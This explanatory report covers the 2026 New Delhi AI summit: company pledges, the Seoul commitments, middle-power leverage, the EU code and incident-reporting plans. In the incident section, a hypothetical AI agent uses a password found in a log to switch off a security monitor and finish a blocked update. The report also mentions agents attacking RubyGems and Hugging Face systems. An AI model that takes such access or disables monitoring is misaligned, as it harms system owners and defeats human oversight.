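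Amodei hopes for an extra year or two of safety research, but if the American lead is six months, American companies can delay by a total of only six months before they lose it. Any further delay depends on China. He responds, in comments quoted by ABC News, that each side would lose little by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", much as Cold War missile limits left both sides able to deter an attack. This is a good argument for a joint agreement, but each government would still need to verify that the other was complying.

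Critics also object that the terms are vague. Superintelligence has no agreed test, and Berkowitz questioned whether the company heads agreed on what "slow" meant. Legislators can accept somewhat arbitrary limits, such as road speed limits, but a vague promise is worse because a company can keep it without changing anything.

Some critics also suspect the companies' motives. Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said their statements were otherwise a bid to shape regulation in their own favour. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and opposed letting the industry regulate itself. Embedded evaluators address part of this criticism, provided companies can't remove them after a bad report.

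The most common objection in India to slowing frontier AI is that poorer countries might lose its benefits. Analysts told CNA (*Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing*, 2026) that wider adoption was a more immediate concern for India than a slowdown, since the country was not at the frontier. But during a pause on new frontier models, an Indian clinic could still adopt existing ones, and developers could keep adapting them to more languages. The larger loss would come later, from delayed medicines and other discoveries, and it would affect rich countries too. Amodei, who favours slowing down, wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

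A pause could also lock in today's ranking of countries. MK (2026) accepts this danger in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, an opinion piece in the Indian newspaper The Pioneer, but still wants India to seek a temporary pacing agreement with the United States, China and other frontier states. The agreement would include outside inspection, a fixed review date and capability thresholds that trigger more testing or a halt. In return for restraint, countries without frontier companies would get wider access to AI, public computing power and systems in their own languages.

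## What did AI companies say and promise?

On 19 February 2026, AI companies at the New Delhi summit voluntarily promised to publish statistics on how people use their models and to test the models in more languages and cultural settings. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called these promises "a pair of safety commitments", but neither deals with weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

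Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's IT minister, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at the opening ceremony. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), he introduced "two significant commitments" but listed four because he repeated parts of the second. He called 12 leaders to the stage by first name, and Narendra Modi joined them.

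In their speeches, the heads of the largest AI companies talked mostly about India's economic prospects, according to *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic said advanced AI might bring India 25% annual growth, compared with 10% for rich countries, and conceded that the numbers might "sound absurd". Sam Altman of OpenAI, however, warned of a global totalitarian regime and said the way to avert it was to spread AI development more widely. The hall was more than half empty because the organisers had restricted entry at short notice.

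The companies had a lot of business to do in India that week. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) lists Anthropic's first Indian office and its partnership with the IT company Infosys, OpenAI's deal to become the first customer of a new Tata data centre, and Google's existing plan for a $15 billion AI hub. Companies seeking the Indian government's goodwill had good reason to sign a modest pledge that it wanted, so their signatures are weak evidence of how seriously they took the pledge.

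### Who signed, and who declined?

The Asia Group, a consultancy, names 11 signatories: seven international companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four Indian developers (BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket). *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) counts 13, two more than The Asia Group names.

Two other companies declined to sign, according to Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras and the Indian chair of the Safe and Trusted AI Working Group. In a June interview with Nidhi Singh of Carnegie India, *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (2026), he said this had "sidetracked" the process but did not name the companies.

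The evidence doesn't show who refused to sign. Elon Musk's xAI and the French developer Mistral are obvious candidates, because both signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 and neither is among the 11 named signatories. But either could be one of the two unnamed signatories, or the Indian government may never have asked them.

### Usage statistics

Companies promised to analyse how people use their AI systems and to publish the results by the next summit, which is in Geneva in 2027. They will first anonymise the data by removing anything that identifies a user, and then aggregate it, so that they report only totals for large groups. They can publish the figures themselves or through international collaborations, according to Kumar (2026), in *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?*

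This is the data that Abhishek Singh of the IndiaAI Mission had said he wanted for planning worker retraining. It could help a labour ministry decide where to start, for example by showing that accountants in one state were handing whole tasks to AI while those in another barely used it. The figures would still have gaps, because each company sees only its own products and none would count a clinic that runs a downloaded model on its own computers. Vaishnaw also announced no common categories, so one company could count messages and another users.

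The statistics are close to useless for assessing frontier risk. If people have a billion conversations with a model in a week and seek help with a weapon in 200 of them, those 200 make up 0.00002% of the total. A table of uses rounded to a tenth of a percent would show them as zero, and a company that leaves out small groups to protect privacy would omit them. The figures would also not cover any model that a company uses internally before release.

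Two signatories were already publishing this kind of research. Anthropic launched its Economic Index, a recurring report on how people use Claude for work, in February 2025, and OpenAI published a large study of ChatGPT use that September. Another report from either company would be weak evidence that the pledge had changed anything. A better test is whether signatories that have published less produce comparable research before the Geneva summit. The deadline is in 2027, so no company can have broken this promise yet.

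The Asia Group expects companies to report their progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima framework, the G7 reporting system that Mathias Cormann praised at the ministerial panel. Companies can submit reports at any time, and those that arrived by 1 September 2026 will feed into the next review, according to OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Brookings found that the format makes reports hard to compare and recommended stronger checks on their contents. A company could therefore use the summit's language to describe its progress without anyone confirming the claim.

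### Tests in more languages

The other promise was to improve how companies evaluate AI across languages, cultures and real-world uses. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026) reports that companies will work with governments and local organisations on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for underrepresented languages. Companies can choose their own tools and methods, so one could meet the pledge with an easy test.

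Civil society groups had campaigned for such a pledge for years. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call it the first of its kind and a "massive step forward", but worry that it could become a box-checking exercise. They cite a Microsoft Research survey that found many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark.

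Translating an English test doesn't solve the problem. Bhatia and colleagues give the example of tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in most Western countries. A health test written for Western patients and translated into Hindi might contain few questions about tuberculosis, so a model could score well and still give Indian patients bad advice. It is better to write the test with people who know the subject locally. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, did this with India's community health workers, who explained which words patients use and how long they want answers to be.

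Bhatia and colleagues also want independent evaluators. Some companies already give outside researchers access to their models, but the companies choose the researchers. When a company does its own testing, Bhatia and colleagues want it to publish detailed results regularly.

This pledge could reduce frontier risk more than the usage statistics could. If a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Marathi, a malicious user can get the answer with a translation app. Companies could find such gaps by testing refusals in many languages. But Vaishnaw announced no requirement to include dangerous requests, so a company could keep its promise by testing only harmless questions, such as ones about crop prices or school exams.

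Some work began straight away. At the summit, Anthropic announced locally relevant evaluations with three organisations that work in India: Karya on language data, Digital Green on farming and Adalat AI on the courts. Cohere released models that cover more than 70 languages, though these are products rather than evaluations.

### The industry evening

A few hours after Vaishnaw's announcement, AI Safety Connect and DGA Group held their event for companies at The Imperial Hotel. Cyrus Hodes welcomed the new pledges but said they did not address "the hard questions" of how companies make safety decisions at the frontier, how they assess risks before deployment, and how "we hold each other accountable when things go wrong".

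Officials from the southern state of Telangana opened the evening. The state's IT minister, Duddilla Sridhar Babu, rejected the idea that the Global South was waiting for others to write safety standards. "We are writing them here, in real time, for 40 million people," he said. He promised that Telangana would help build regulation alongside groups such as AI Safety Connect. The organisers' release, which Lokmat Times carried, describes a state platform that shares anonymised public data with start-ups and researchers, but it does not describe a safety standard for frontier models.

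| Panel | Organisations represented | Moderator | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding at the Frontier | Google DeepMind, Mastercard, ServiceNow | Amlan Mohanty, Carnegie India | How companies make safety judgements when they test and deploy AI in live settings |
| Governing Frontier AI for Secure Deployment | Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the Frontier Model Forum, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Paul Triolo, DGA Group | How to apply safety practices under different national rules |

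The release names the organisations but not the panellists, and gives none of their answers. Google DeepMind was the only one of the three companies on the panel about frontier decisions that develops frontier models. Mastercard and ServiceNow, a business software company, could speak about what customers need from a developer, but that is different from how a developer decides whether to release a dangerous model.

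The other panel had people better placed to answer Hodes, from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' own safety body, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government office that tests their models. The panel discussed "operational compatibility", meaning that a company could satisfy several countries' rules with the same safety work. The US centre took part the day before Michael Kratsios rejected global governance of AI, but the US government can support operational compatibility without accepting any global authority.

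Hodes and Nicolas Miailhe ended by asking companies to do three things:

- develop a shared language for safety, within companies and between them
- let governments, including those of middle powers, help write standards instead of just receiving them
- bring something concrete to the next meeting, such as a commitment, a pilot project or a metric

The last request was the easiest to check and very easy to satisfy, since almost any company can produce a metric. The release mentions no company that accepted any of the three requests. Miailhe said there was a gap between what people in the room wanted and what they could do to put safety standards into practice.

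### What companies had already promised in Seoul

Much of what Hodes wanted was already in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which many of the same companies had made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that these were meant to make companies identify dangerous capabilities in advance and plan what to do if a model reached them. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the US research institute IAPS, calls the New Delhi pledges a retreat from those commitments.

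| Subject | Seoul, 2024 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Throughout a model's life cycle | No pledge |
| Limits | Companies define thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable | No pledge |
| If a company cannot keep risk below the threshold | It does not develop or deploy the model | No pledge |
| Information for governments | Details too sensitive to publish, shared with trusted bodies such as the home government | Published usage statistics |
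| Role of outsiders | Companies explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks and checking compliance | Work with governments and local groups on language tests |
| Languages and cultures | Not a central subject | Better evaluation, especially for underrepresented languages |
| Legal force | None | None |

The details in the rows on sensitive information and outsiders come from the text in ETO AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The New Delhi pledges did not cancel the Seoul promises, but Vaishnaw gave companies that signed both no new deadline for keeping those promises and no occasion to report on them. Perrigo noted that the New Delhi text did not overtly mention earlier summits' work on AI risks.

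### Have companies kept the Seoul promises?

AI companies have kept some of their promises. The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025, and the largest developers did. But IAPS wrote after the Delhi summit that several signatories still had not published one, and that companies varied a lot in how open they were and how much outside evaluation they allowed.

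Companies have a worse record on the most important promise, which was not to develop or deploy a model above an intolerable threshold. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near specified danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes the reviewers calling this "moving the goalposts". Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got Cs, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

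The graders are not neutral, since the institute campaigns on extreme AI risk and one of the seven reviewers was Stuart Russell of IASEAI. Mistral objected that the index penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls, and said it is also risky for a few companies to decide behind closed doors what is safe. Four of the nine companies, including all three that failed, did not answer the institute's survey. These are good reasons to be careful with the grades, but they matter less for the finding about pauses, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a company's published policy.

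Companies could weaken their policies this way because the Seoul text let each company set its own thresholds. Suppose a developer promises to pause if a model can do a month of AI research unaided. As its next model approaches that level, the developer rewrites the policy so that it will pause only if its rivals do. If they don't, it can release the model and correctly say that it followed its own policy. A stricter commitment would need thresholds that the company could not change without outside approval.

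In September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and by November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. This goes further towards answering Hodes's questions than anything in the New Delhi pledges, because the evaluators could see how a company makes a decision as well as what it publishes afterwards. But this step was also voluntary, and it came after a summer of serious incidents.

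### The case for a light pledge

In the interview with Nidhi Singh, Ravindran defended the New Delhi commitments by arguing that nobody can tell which problems deserve attention without measuring first. He said AI is spreading faster in some sectors and countries than in others, and a government can't make sensible policy without knowing where. He also counts job losses as a safety issue, because he doesn't think AI is ready to act independently and worries about employers putting it in charge of work that people used to do.

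This is a good argument for collecting data on jobs, but it doesn't apply to frontier risk. A government that wants to know whether a model can help build a weapon needs tests of that model, which usage statistics can't replace. The companies had agreed in Seoul to assess such risks, so agreeing to share more of those results would have been measurement too.

Ravindran also makes a political argument. The negotiators kept the guarantees "lightweight", and in return the major companies publicly promised to consider the Global South. He thinks this promise is worth having regardless of how the companies follow up. He is probably right, since the earlier summits produced no company pledge on underrepresented languages.

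It is less clear that companies needed light terms to take part. The Seoul commitments were much more demanding on paper, yet 16 companies signed at the start, including only one Chinese frontier company. Nvidia, Magic AI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, according to MLex (2025). New Delhi attracted 13 signatories, and it lost two companies even with its easier terms. None of the 11 named signatories was Chinese.

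The comparison with Seoul is a little unfair to the Indian negotiators, because the US government supported international work on frontier safety in 2024 but was openly hostile to global governance by 2026. Companies may also have found the Seoul text less demanding than it looked, because they could write their own thresholds. A stricter New Delhi pledge might well have lost more than two companies. But the hosts could have asked for something modest on severe risk, such as a progress report on the Seoul promises, and there is little sign that they tried.

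### The EU's code and the powers behind it

Lucilla Sioli of the European AI Office described the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI at AI Safety Connect's main day on 18 February. The code is voluntary, but it explains how to comply with binding duties under the EU's AI Act. A company that refuses to sign still has those duties and must find another way to show that it meets them.

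The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to developers of the most capable models, and it largely overlaps with the Seoul commitments. A signatory has to write a safety framework, assess risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and decide in advance what level of risk it will accept. It may go ahead with a model only if the risks are acceptable. It also has to send the AI Office a report on the model and tell it about serious incidents.

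Sioli counted 27 signatories, about twice as many as in New Delhi, but the numbers aren't directly comparable because many of the 27 are small and have no frontier model. Among the large developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed, xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Meta had signed in Seoul and New Delhi, where no regulator could enforce its promises, which suggests that companies consider whether a promise is enforceable as well as its content.

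When Sioli spoke, these developers already had duties under EU law, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents from a developer and, if those are not enough, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also order the developer to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

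Unlike either summit pledge, the code is backed by these powers. If a company quietly weakens its framework, an official can ask why, and a bad answer can cost the company money. The code still leaves developers a lot of room to decide which risks are acceptable, and the Commission will need staff who understand the models well enough to challenge those decisions. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Commission's authority is less certain over companies' own tests, where the incidents of summer 2026 began.

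People outside Europe may benefit too, because developers often sell the same model everywhere. But the full safety reports go to the EU's AI Office, and a regulator in India or Brazil has no right to see them.

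## What can countries without frontier AI companies do?

Countries without frontier AI companies can set conditions on the AI products they buy or allow into their markets, and a few control parts of the chip supply chain. Speakers at AI Safety Connect's events argued that middle powers could shape frontier AI if they used this leverage together. Their argument is fairly strong for the products companies sell, but much weaker for the models companies build and use internally.

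### The case for middle-power leverage

The Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, spoke on 18 February in a session on middle powers called "Bending the Bell Curve", according to Asianet Newsable's *Dutch PM Dick Schoof Hails India's AI Boom at AI Impact Summit* (2026). "We are not powerless spectators watching from the sidelines," he said, according to Lokmat Times. He argued that middle powers make up the largest part of the world economy, and he wanted them to cooperate on shared standards. His economic claim holds if "middle powers" means every country except the United States and China, which together produce a little over 40% of world output. But those other countries have very different interests and rarely negotiate as a group.

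At a press conference the next day, Schoof went further, calling for countries to work together without the United States and China and "to own our own AI", according to ThePrint's *In Delhi for AI Summit, Dutch PM Schoof calls for global collaboration* (2026). He cited a similar appeal that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made to middle powers at Davos in January.

The bloc could own AI instead of bargaining over other people's. This would make it less dependent on foreign companies, but if it built its own frontier models, it would add another competitor to the race that worried Nicolas Miailhe and Jaan Tallinn. It would also start from a weak position. In *Speech by David van Weel at the AI Summit Brainport 2025*, the Dutch minister said that European countries were highly dependent on the United States and China at every level of the AI value chain.

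Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute preferred bargaining. DQ Channels reported that he told the press briefing that "demand-side countries", those that mostly buy AI, could achieve a lot if they banded together. Renata Dwan of the Simon Institute similarly wanted the Global South to set its own demands instead of just receiving the technology.

### Were the figures right?

Dwan and Brakel supported their arguments with figures on how few countries control AI. Most of Dwan's figures closely resemble those in the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025), but she appears to have misremembered an important one. Brakel's figure matches Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country*.

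| Figure given in Delhi | Published figure |
|---|---|
| 87% of notable AI models come from the United States and China (Dwan) | 87% come from high-income countries, a group that does not include China |
| 91% of venture capital goes to high-income countries (Dwan) | The same |
| 7% of data centres are in the Global South (Dwan) | Middle- and low-income countries, including China, have 23% of rented data-centre capacity |
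| 40% of ChatGPT's users live in middle-income countries (Dwan) | More than 40% of its traffic came from these countries in mid-2025 |
| 90% of computing power is in the United States and China (Brakel) | About 75% was in the United States and 15% in China in May 2025 |

The 7% may leave out China. Lower-middle-income countries, such as India, have only 5% of the capacity and low-income countries have less than 0.1%.

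The mistake about models doesn't undermine Dwan's point that AI development is concentrated. American organisations produced 59 notable models in 2025 and Chinese organisations produced 35, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026). But the correct version of her figure exposes a problem for Schoof's bloc. High-income countries have 87% of the models and 91% of the venture capital. The Netherlands is in that group and India is not, so the two may want quite different things from an alliance.

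Brakel's 90% also makes China look like a more equal partner than it is. His figure fits where large computing clusters are located, but Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71%, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Demand-side countries would therefore be bargaining mostly with a few companies under one government.

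### Joint purchasing

Eileen Donahoe, who moderated the ministerial panel on 20 February, said that middle powers could use pooled resources, market leverage, influence over norms and new kinds of regulation. Speakers at the press briefing had also mentioned government purchasing and standards, according to Voice&Data.

Joint purchasing makes it expensive for a seller to refuse the buyers' conditions. Suppose ten countries each provide 2% of an AI company's revenue and want an independent safety test that would cost the company 5% of its revenue. If one country refuses to buy without the test, the company loses 2% and has no financial reason to agree. If three refuse, it loses 6%, so the test is cheaper. All ten account for 20%, so the coalition would still succeed if seven members dropped out.

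Revenue matters more here than the number of users. Middle-income countries send ChatGPT a large share of its traffic, but a free user in Jakarta brings in little money. Purchasing power also gives countries influence only over products that are for sale. A health ministry can refuse to buy a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but it has no contract for a model that a company uses only in its own research.

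### Supply chains

The Netherlands and Taiwan have more leverage because the most advanced chips depend on ASML and TSMC. However, Stanford HAI notes that a TSMC expansion in the United States began operating in 2025.

Other middle powers play a smaller part in the trade. Taiwan, Singapore, South Korea, Malaysia and Japan are among the ten largest exporters of AI-related goods, according to figures from the insurer Allianz Trade, reported in Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*. That category was worth $3.8 trillion in 2025 and includes a lot of ordinary computing equipment. A large share of exports gives a country little leverage if customers can buy the same goods elsewhere.

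Even ASML would be hard to use as a threat. Its main customers are chipmakers, including TSMC and South Korean companies, so an embargo would hurt other middle powers before it affected an AI company in California. It also wouldn't affect chips already in use. Schoof showed no sign of wanting to use ASML this way, and in Delhi he presented it as a company keen to invest in India.

Most middle powers lack control over semiconductor supply chains, and Open Future's *What Delhi revealed about the challenge of AI sovereignty* (2026) identifies this as one of the main limits on their ambitions.

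### Standards and regulation

Regulation reaches further than purchasing because it also applies to products that people use for free. But Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, told the panel that the technology her citizens rely on comes from elsewhere and often falls outside Singapore's jurisdiction. She insisted that small states still have some agency.

The European Commission's new powers over developers are the most developed version of this lever. A smaller country could ask developers for the evidence they already prepare for the Commission. This would add little work for developers, so they would have less reason to leave the market, and the country wouldn't need to write its own tests from scratch. The country would still need people who could understand the evidence and act on it.

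### How Cormann's incident plan would work

Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, told the panel that the most critical piece of frontier safety infrastructure was "coordinated transparency and incident reporting". Digital Watch's transcript has him describing three steps, of which only the first was in operation:

1. Companies describe how they manage AI risks, using the G7's Hiroshima reporting framework.
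2. Companies share information about failures and near misses in a common format. The Global Partnership on AI, which works with the OECD, has a framework for this.
3. Over time, the system could grow into an international response centre that coordinates alerts between governments and AI companies. Companies that reported in good faith would not face commercial or legal penalties for doing so.

The OECD could plausibly write a common format. Fifty countries adhere to its AI principles, and Cormann said its definition of an AI system had influenced both the EU's AI Act and American executive orders. But getting companies to admit to embarrassing failures is much harder than getting governments to agree on a definition.

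### One incident, from hospital to alert

Suppose a hospital group in Kuala Lumpur uses an AI agent to update its appointment software. The update fails because the agent lacks permission. The agent then finds an administrator's password in a log file, uses it to switch off a security monitor, and completes the update. A technician notices 40 minutes later. No patient is harmed, so this is a near miss.

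The developer has already published a report on its risk management, so the hospital can see how the developer says it handles incidents. The hospital contacts the developer, which checks its records and finds that the same model did the same thing for two customers abroad.

Next, the developer fills in the common form. The form might list the model's version, the agent's permissions, what the agent did, the likely cause and which other customers could have the same problem. An official in Nairobi who receives a similar complaint can match the two cases, which would be much harder if each country used its own categories.

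If a response centre exists, it removes the hospital's name and sends an alert to governments and other developers the same day. Hospitals elsewhere remove passwords from their logs, and rival companies check whether their own agents would do the same. Without the centre, the report could sit in a database until somebody happened to read it.

Real incidents suggest such warnings could be valuable. OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a public library of software, two months before they got into Hugging Face's systems, according to a Reuters report cited by MK. If OpenAI knew about the earlier attack at the time, an alert could have given other companies two months to prepare. But companies can only report what they notice, and Anthropic didn't find its January incident until August. The plan therefore depends on companies monitoring their own models well, including unreleased ones.

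The protection for companies is the hardest part to design. If it is too weak, companies' lawyers will advise them not to report, but if it is too strong, a company could report a serious accident just to escape liability. American aviation offers a reasonable compromise. The regulator generally waives the penalty for pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days, but not if there was an accident or a crime. An AI version could protect the developer for reporting the near miss in Kuala Lumpur but let a family sue if a patient had died.

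Protecting developers from commercial penalties is harder still. A hospital that reads the alert may switch to another supplier. The centre could leave out the developer's name, but then other customers wouldn't know whether they were using the faulty model.

Governments have since worked on parts of this problem, though not necessarily on Cormann's plan. The United States and China moved towards their own emergency channel in the autumn, and the British mission to the UN scheduled a rehearsal for a frontier AI incident in September. The US-China channel could carry the most serious warnings quickly, but it would give Malaysia or Kenya no right to receive them.

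### Enforcement, expertise and money

Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, thought institutions were what was missing. Donahoe said that Malaysia had established the ASEAN AI Safety Network while chairing the Association of Southeast Asian Nations in 2025, and that an AI governance bill was due in its parliament in 2026. She asked him what ASEAN should do in the next 12 to 18 months to make the network more than an aspiration.

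Gobind wanted each country to build an agency that could enforce its own rules, then share what it learned with the rest of ASEAN. He also wanted permanent experts who would prepare for the next generation of technology, so that the work would outlast "the government of the day". He gave no budget, staff numbers or deadline.

His examples of risk were online fraud, deepfakes and harm to children and older people. None of these is a frontier risk in the usual sense, but they are probably a good place to start. Every ASEAN government has voters who lose money to scams, so it has a reason to pay for an agency now. Staff who already exchange warnings about fraud across borders could later pass on warnings about a dangerous model.

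Sangbu Kim, the World Bank's vice-president for digital and AI, was more worried about expertise. He said governments should build safety into AI systems from the start, but that nobody can foresee every new threat, least of all a country with few specialists. He compared AI to a spear that can pierce any shield and a shield that can stop any spear, since it strengthens both attackers and defenders. He said developing countries could keep up only by working closely with advanced companies and governments. He gave the example of a large technology company that uses AI to attack its own systems to find weaknesses.

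Kim's advice makes sense for defending a hospital's network, because the hospital and its supplier both want to keep intruders out. It is riskier for deciding whether the supplier's own model is safe, because a government that learns to test AI from the company it is testing may not learn to ask questions the company would find awkward. Advice from another government's safety institute would be better for this.

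Good public tests would reduce the dependence. Cormann said the OECD had invited developers to submit open-source safety tools for its public catalogue. Teo wanted better testing tools and an updated Singapore Consensus within 12 months, or by February 2027, so it is too early to judge whether she will get them. Kim thought safety was underfunded, so he asked governments to set aside money for it when they design a system.

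The Dutch government followed Schoof's speech with a strategy for working with international partners on AI. Three ministers sent it to parliament in July 2026, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *International strategy for safe and responsible AI transition* (2026). The Dutch industry body Holland High Tech reports that the government wants new coalitions, workable European rules and less dependence on non-European suppliers. The strategy keeps much of what Schoof wanted in Delhi but emphasizes Europe more.

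### Is production too concentrated for outsiders to matter?

Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, doubted that middle powers had much leverage. He told Perrigo that companies develop frontier systems in the United States, to a small extent in China, and "basically nowhere else", so nothing forces those two countries to join a global conversation.

The data support his description. The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models in Epoch AI's database, according to a chart by the writer Dror Poleg with data to August 2026. Isabella Wilkinson of Chatham House, a British foreign affairs institute, also told Perrigo that the main problem was getting countries and companies to talk to each other while they compete so intensely.

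But Leicht's conclusion depends on what the outsiders want. In the purchasing example, ten countries with 20% of a company's revenue could get a test that cost it 5%. They would fail if they demanded that the company stop work on its next model and it expected half its future revenue from that model. Middle powers can probably win modest improvements to products this way, but they have little chance of forcing a halt unless the few countries with vital parts of the supply chain accept very high costs.

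These countries may also find it easier to get information from AI companies than to control them. Reporting an incident doesn't require a company to give up a product, and it can help rivals avoid the same mistake. Even the US government might accept a voluntary reporting system. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) points out that Washington endorsed the non-binding New Delhi Declaration despite opposing formal global governance.

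A coalition would also be hard to keep together, because any member could accept a better deal for itself, such as cheap access to American chips and models, and leave the others to bargain without it. The coalition in the purchasing example can survive several departures, but it will collapse much sooner if its biggest buyers leave first.

### What BRICS left out

India had another chance to organise countries without frontier AI companies in September 2026, when it hosted the leaders of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. The leaders called for AI access, safety, security and international cooperation, especially for the Global South, and promised to improve digital skills. MK complains that they recognised AI's risks but did not propose restraining frontier development, even as the heads of American AI companies were calling for it to slow down.

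The timing partly excuses them. Dario Amodei published his call to pace the frontier on 12 September, and the leaders had left New Delhi by the 14th, so diplomats had almost no time to change a negotiated text. But OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident in July, so they had time to propose something on incident reporting.

BRICS is also a poor fit for Schoof's idea of a bloc without the two AI superpowers, because China is a leading member. Xi Jinping proposed cooperation on open-source AI and large language models at the meeting. This would give poorer countries an alternative to American suppliers, though they could become dependent on Chinese developers instead. It would do little for frontier safety, since nobody can withdraw an open model after release.

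### India's debate about its own institute

The summer's incidents also renewed debate in India over whether the country needs binding oversight and independent testing of frontier systems (Business Standard, *AI agents raise safety concerns*, 2026).

Balaraman Ravindran, the Indian chair of the summit's safety working group, defended the summit's light company pledges in June but has since asked for more. *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (Ravindran and Joshi, 2026) attributes the rogue behaviour of AI agents to unchecked training runs and calls for independent checks and tiered rules on access.

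On 1 October, the Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) warned that if India waited, others would define AI safety for the developing world. India had already announced an IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025, as a network of universities and other partners. The disagreement is therefore about whether India has a body with the staff, money and access to test frontier models.

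Access would be the hardest of these to get, because the developers are abroad and have no general duty to show India their unreleased models. India could make access a condition of large public contracts. That would be a good use of its purchasing power, since a company that wants to sell to Indian ministries could admit a small team of testers at modest cost.

The government has moved more slowly than its critics wanted. On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI within a month. The paper was still not out on 6 December, and the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models as the reason, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). Models will keep advancing, so the ministry could use the same reason to justify a delay at almost any time.

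### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek this "Manchester Compact", according to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

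The proposal is closer to AI Safety Connect's agenda than anything the BRICS leaders agreed. Incident disclosure is central to Cormann's plan, and Indian critics wanted independent checks. Britain also has more to offer than most middle powers, because its AI Security Institute already tests frontier models before release and could share its methods with countries without such access.

Burnham chose the G20, which includes the United States, China, and middle powers such as India and Brazil. This avoids the main weakness of Schoof's bloc, which would leave out the governments with authority over most frontier companies. But the G20 works by consensus, so Washington or Beijing could insist on weaker terms. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*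 (December 2026). If the G20 talks stall, British companies and regulators could be left waiting for both the principles and the law.

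## What did Demis Hassabis ask for, and who agreed?

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, asked for urgent research on the threats from AI and "smart regulation" of the most serious ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that regulation was urgent and suggested an international agency. The US government rejected global governance of AI that week, though by November it was discussing guardrails with China.

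In a BBC interview at the summit, reported on 20 February, Hassabis said that research on the threats had "to be done urgently" and that the industry wanted smart regulation for "the real risks", according to Bernama's *GOOGLE'S AI BOSS CALLS FOR MORE RESEARCH ON THREATS POSED BY AI* (2026). He also wanted strong safeguards against the gravest dangers from increasingly autonomous systems. The two main threats he named were bad actors misusing AI and people losing control of it. Asked whether he could slow things down, he said his company had a part to play but was only one of several in the field.

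He explained the second threat more fully to Bloomberg Television. He said more autonomous systems will be more useful but could end up "doing things that maybe we didn't intend when we designed them". Deccan Chronicle's *Google DeepMind CEO Warns of AI Risks, Calls for Global Cooperation* reports that he doubted whether today's institutions were strong enough for what was coming. He wanted international cooperation "or maybe at least minimum standards" for deploying AI, because it crosses borders.

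Hassabis was milder on the summit stage. In his keynote on 19 February, he called for a scientific effort to understand what AI systems can do and to build guardrails and monitoring, but he never used the word "regulation", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Demis Hassabis* (2026). He also promoted Google's partnership with the Indian conglomerate Reliance. At the plenary that afternoon, he talked about scientific discovery and how much change AI would bring, according to the summary in Digital Watch's *Leaders’ Plenary* (2026). Ministers who heard him only at these sessions probably got a weaker message than the BBC's audience.

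### How soon did the chief executives expect AGI?

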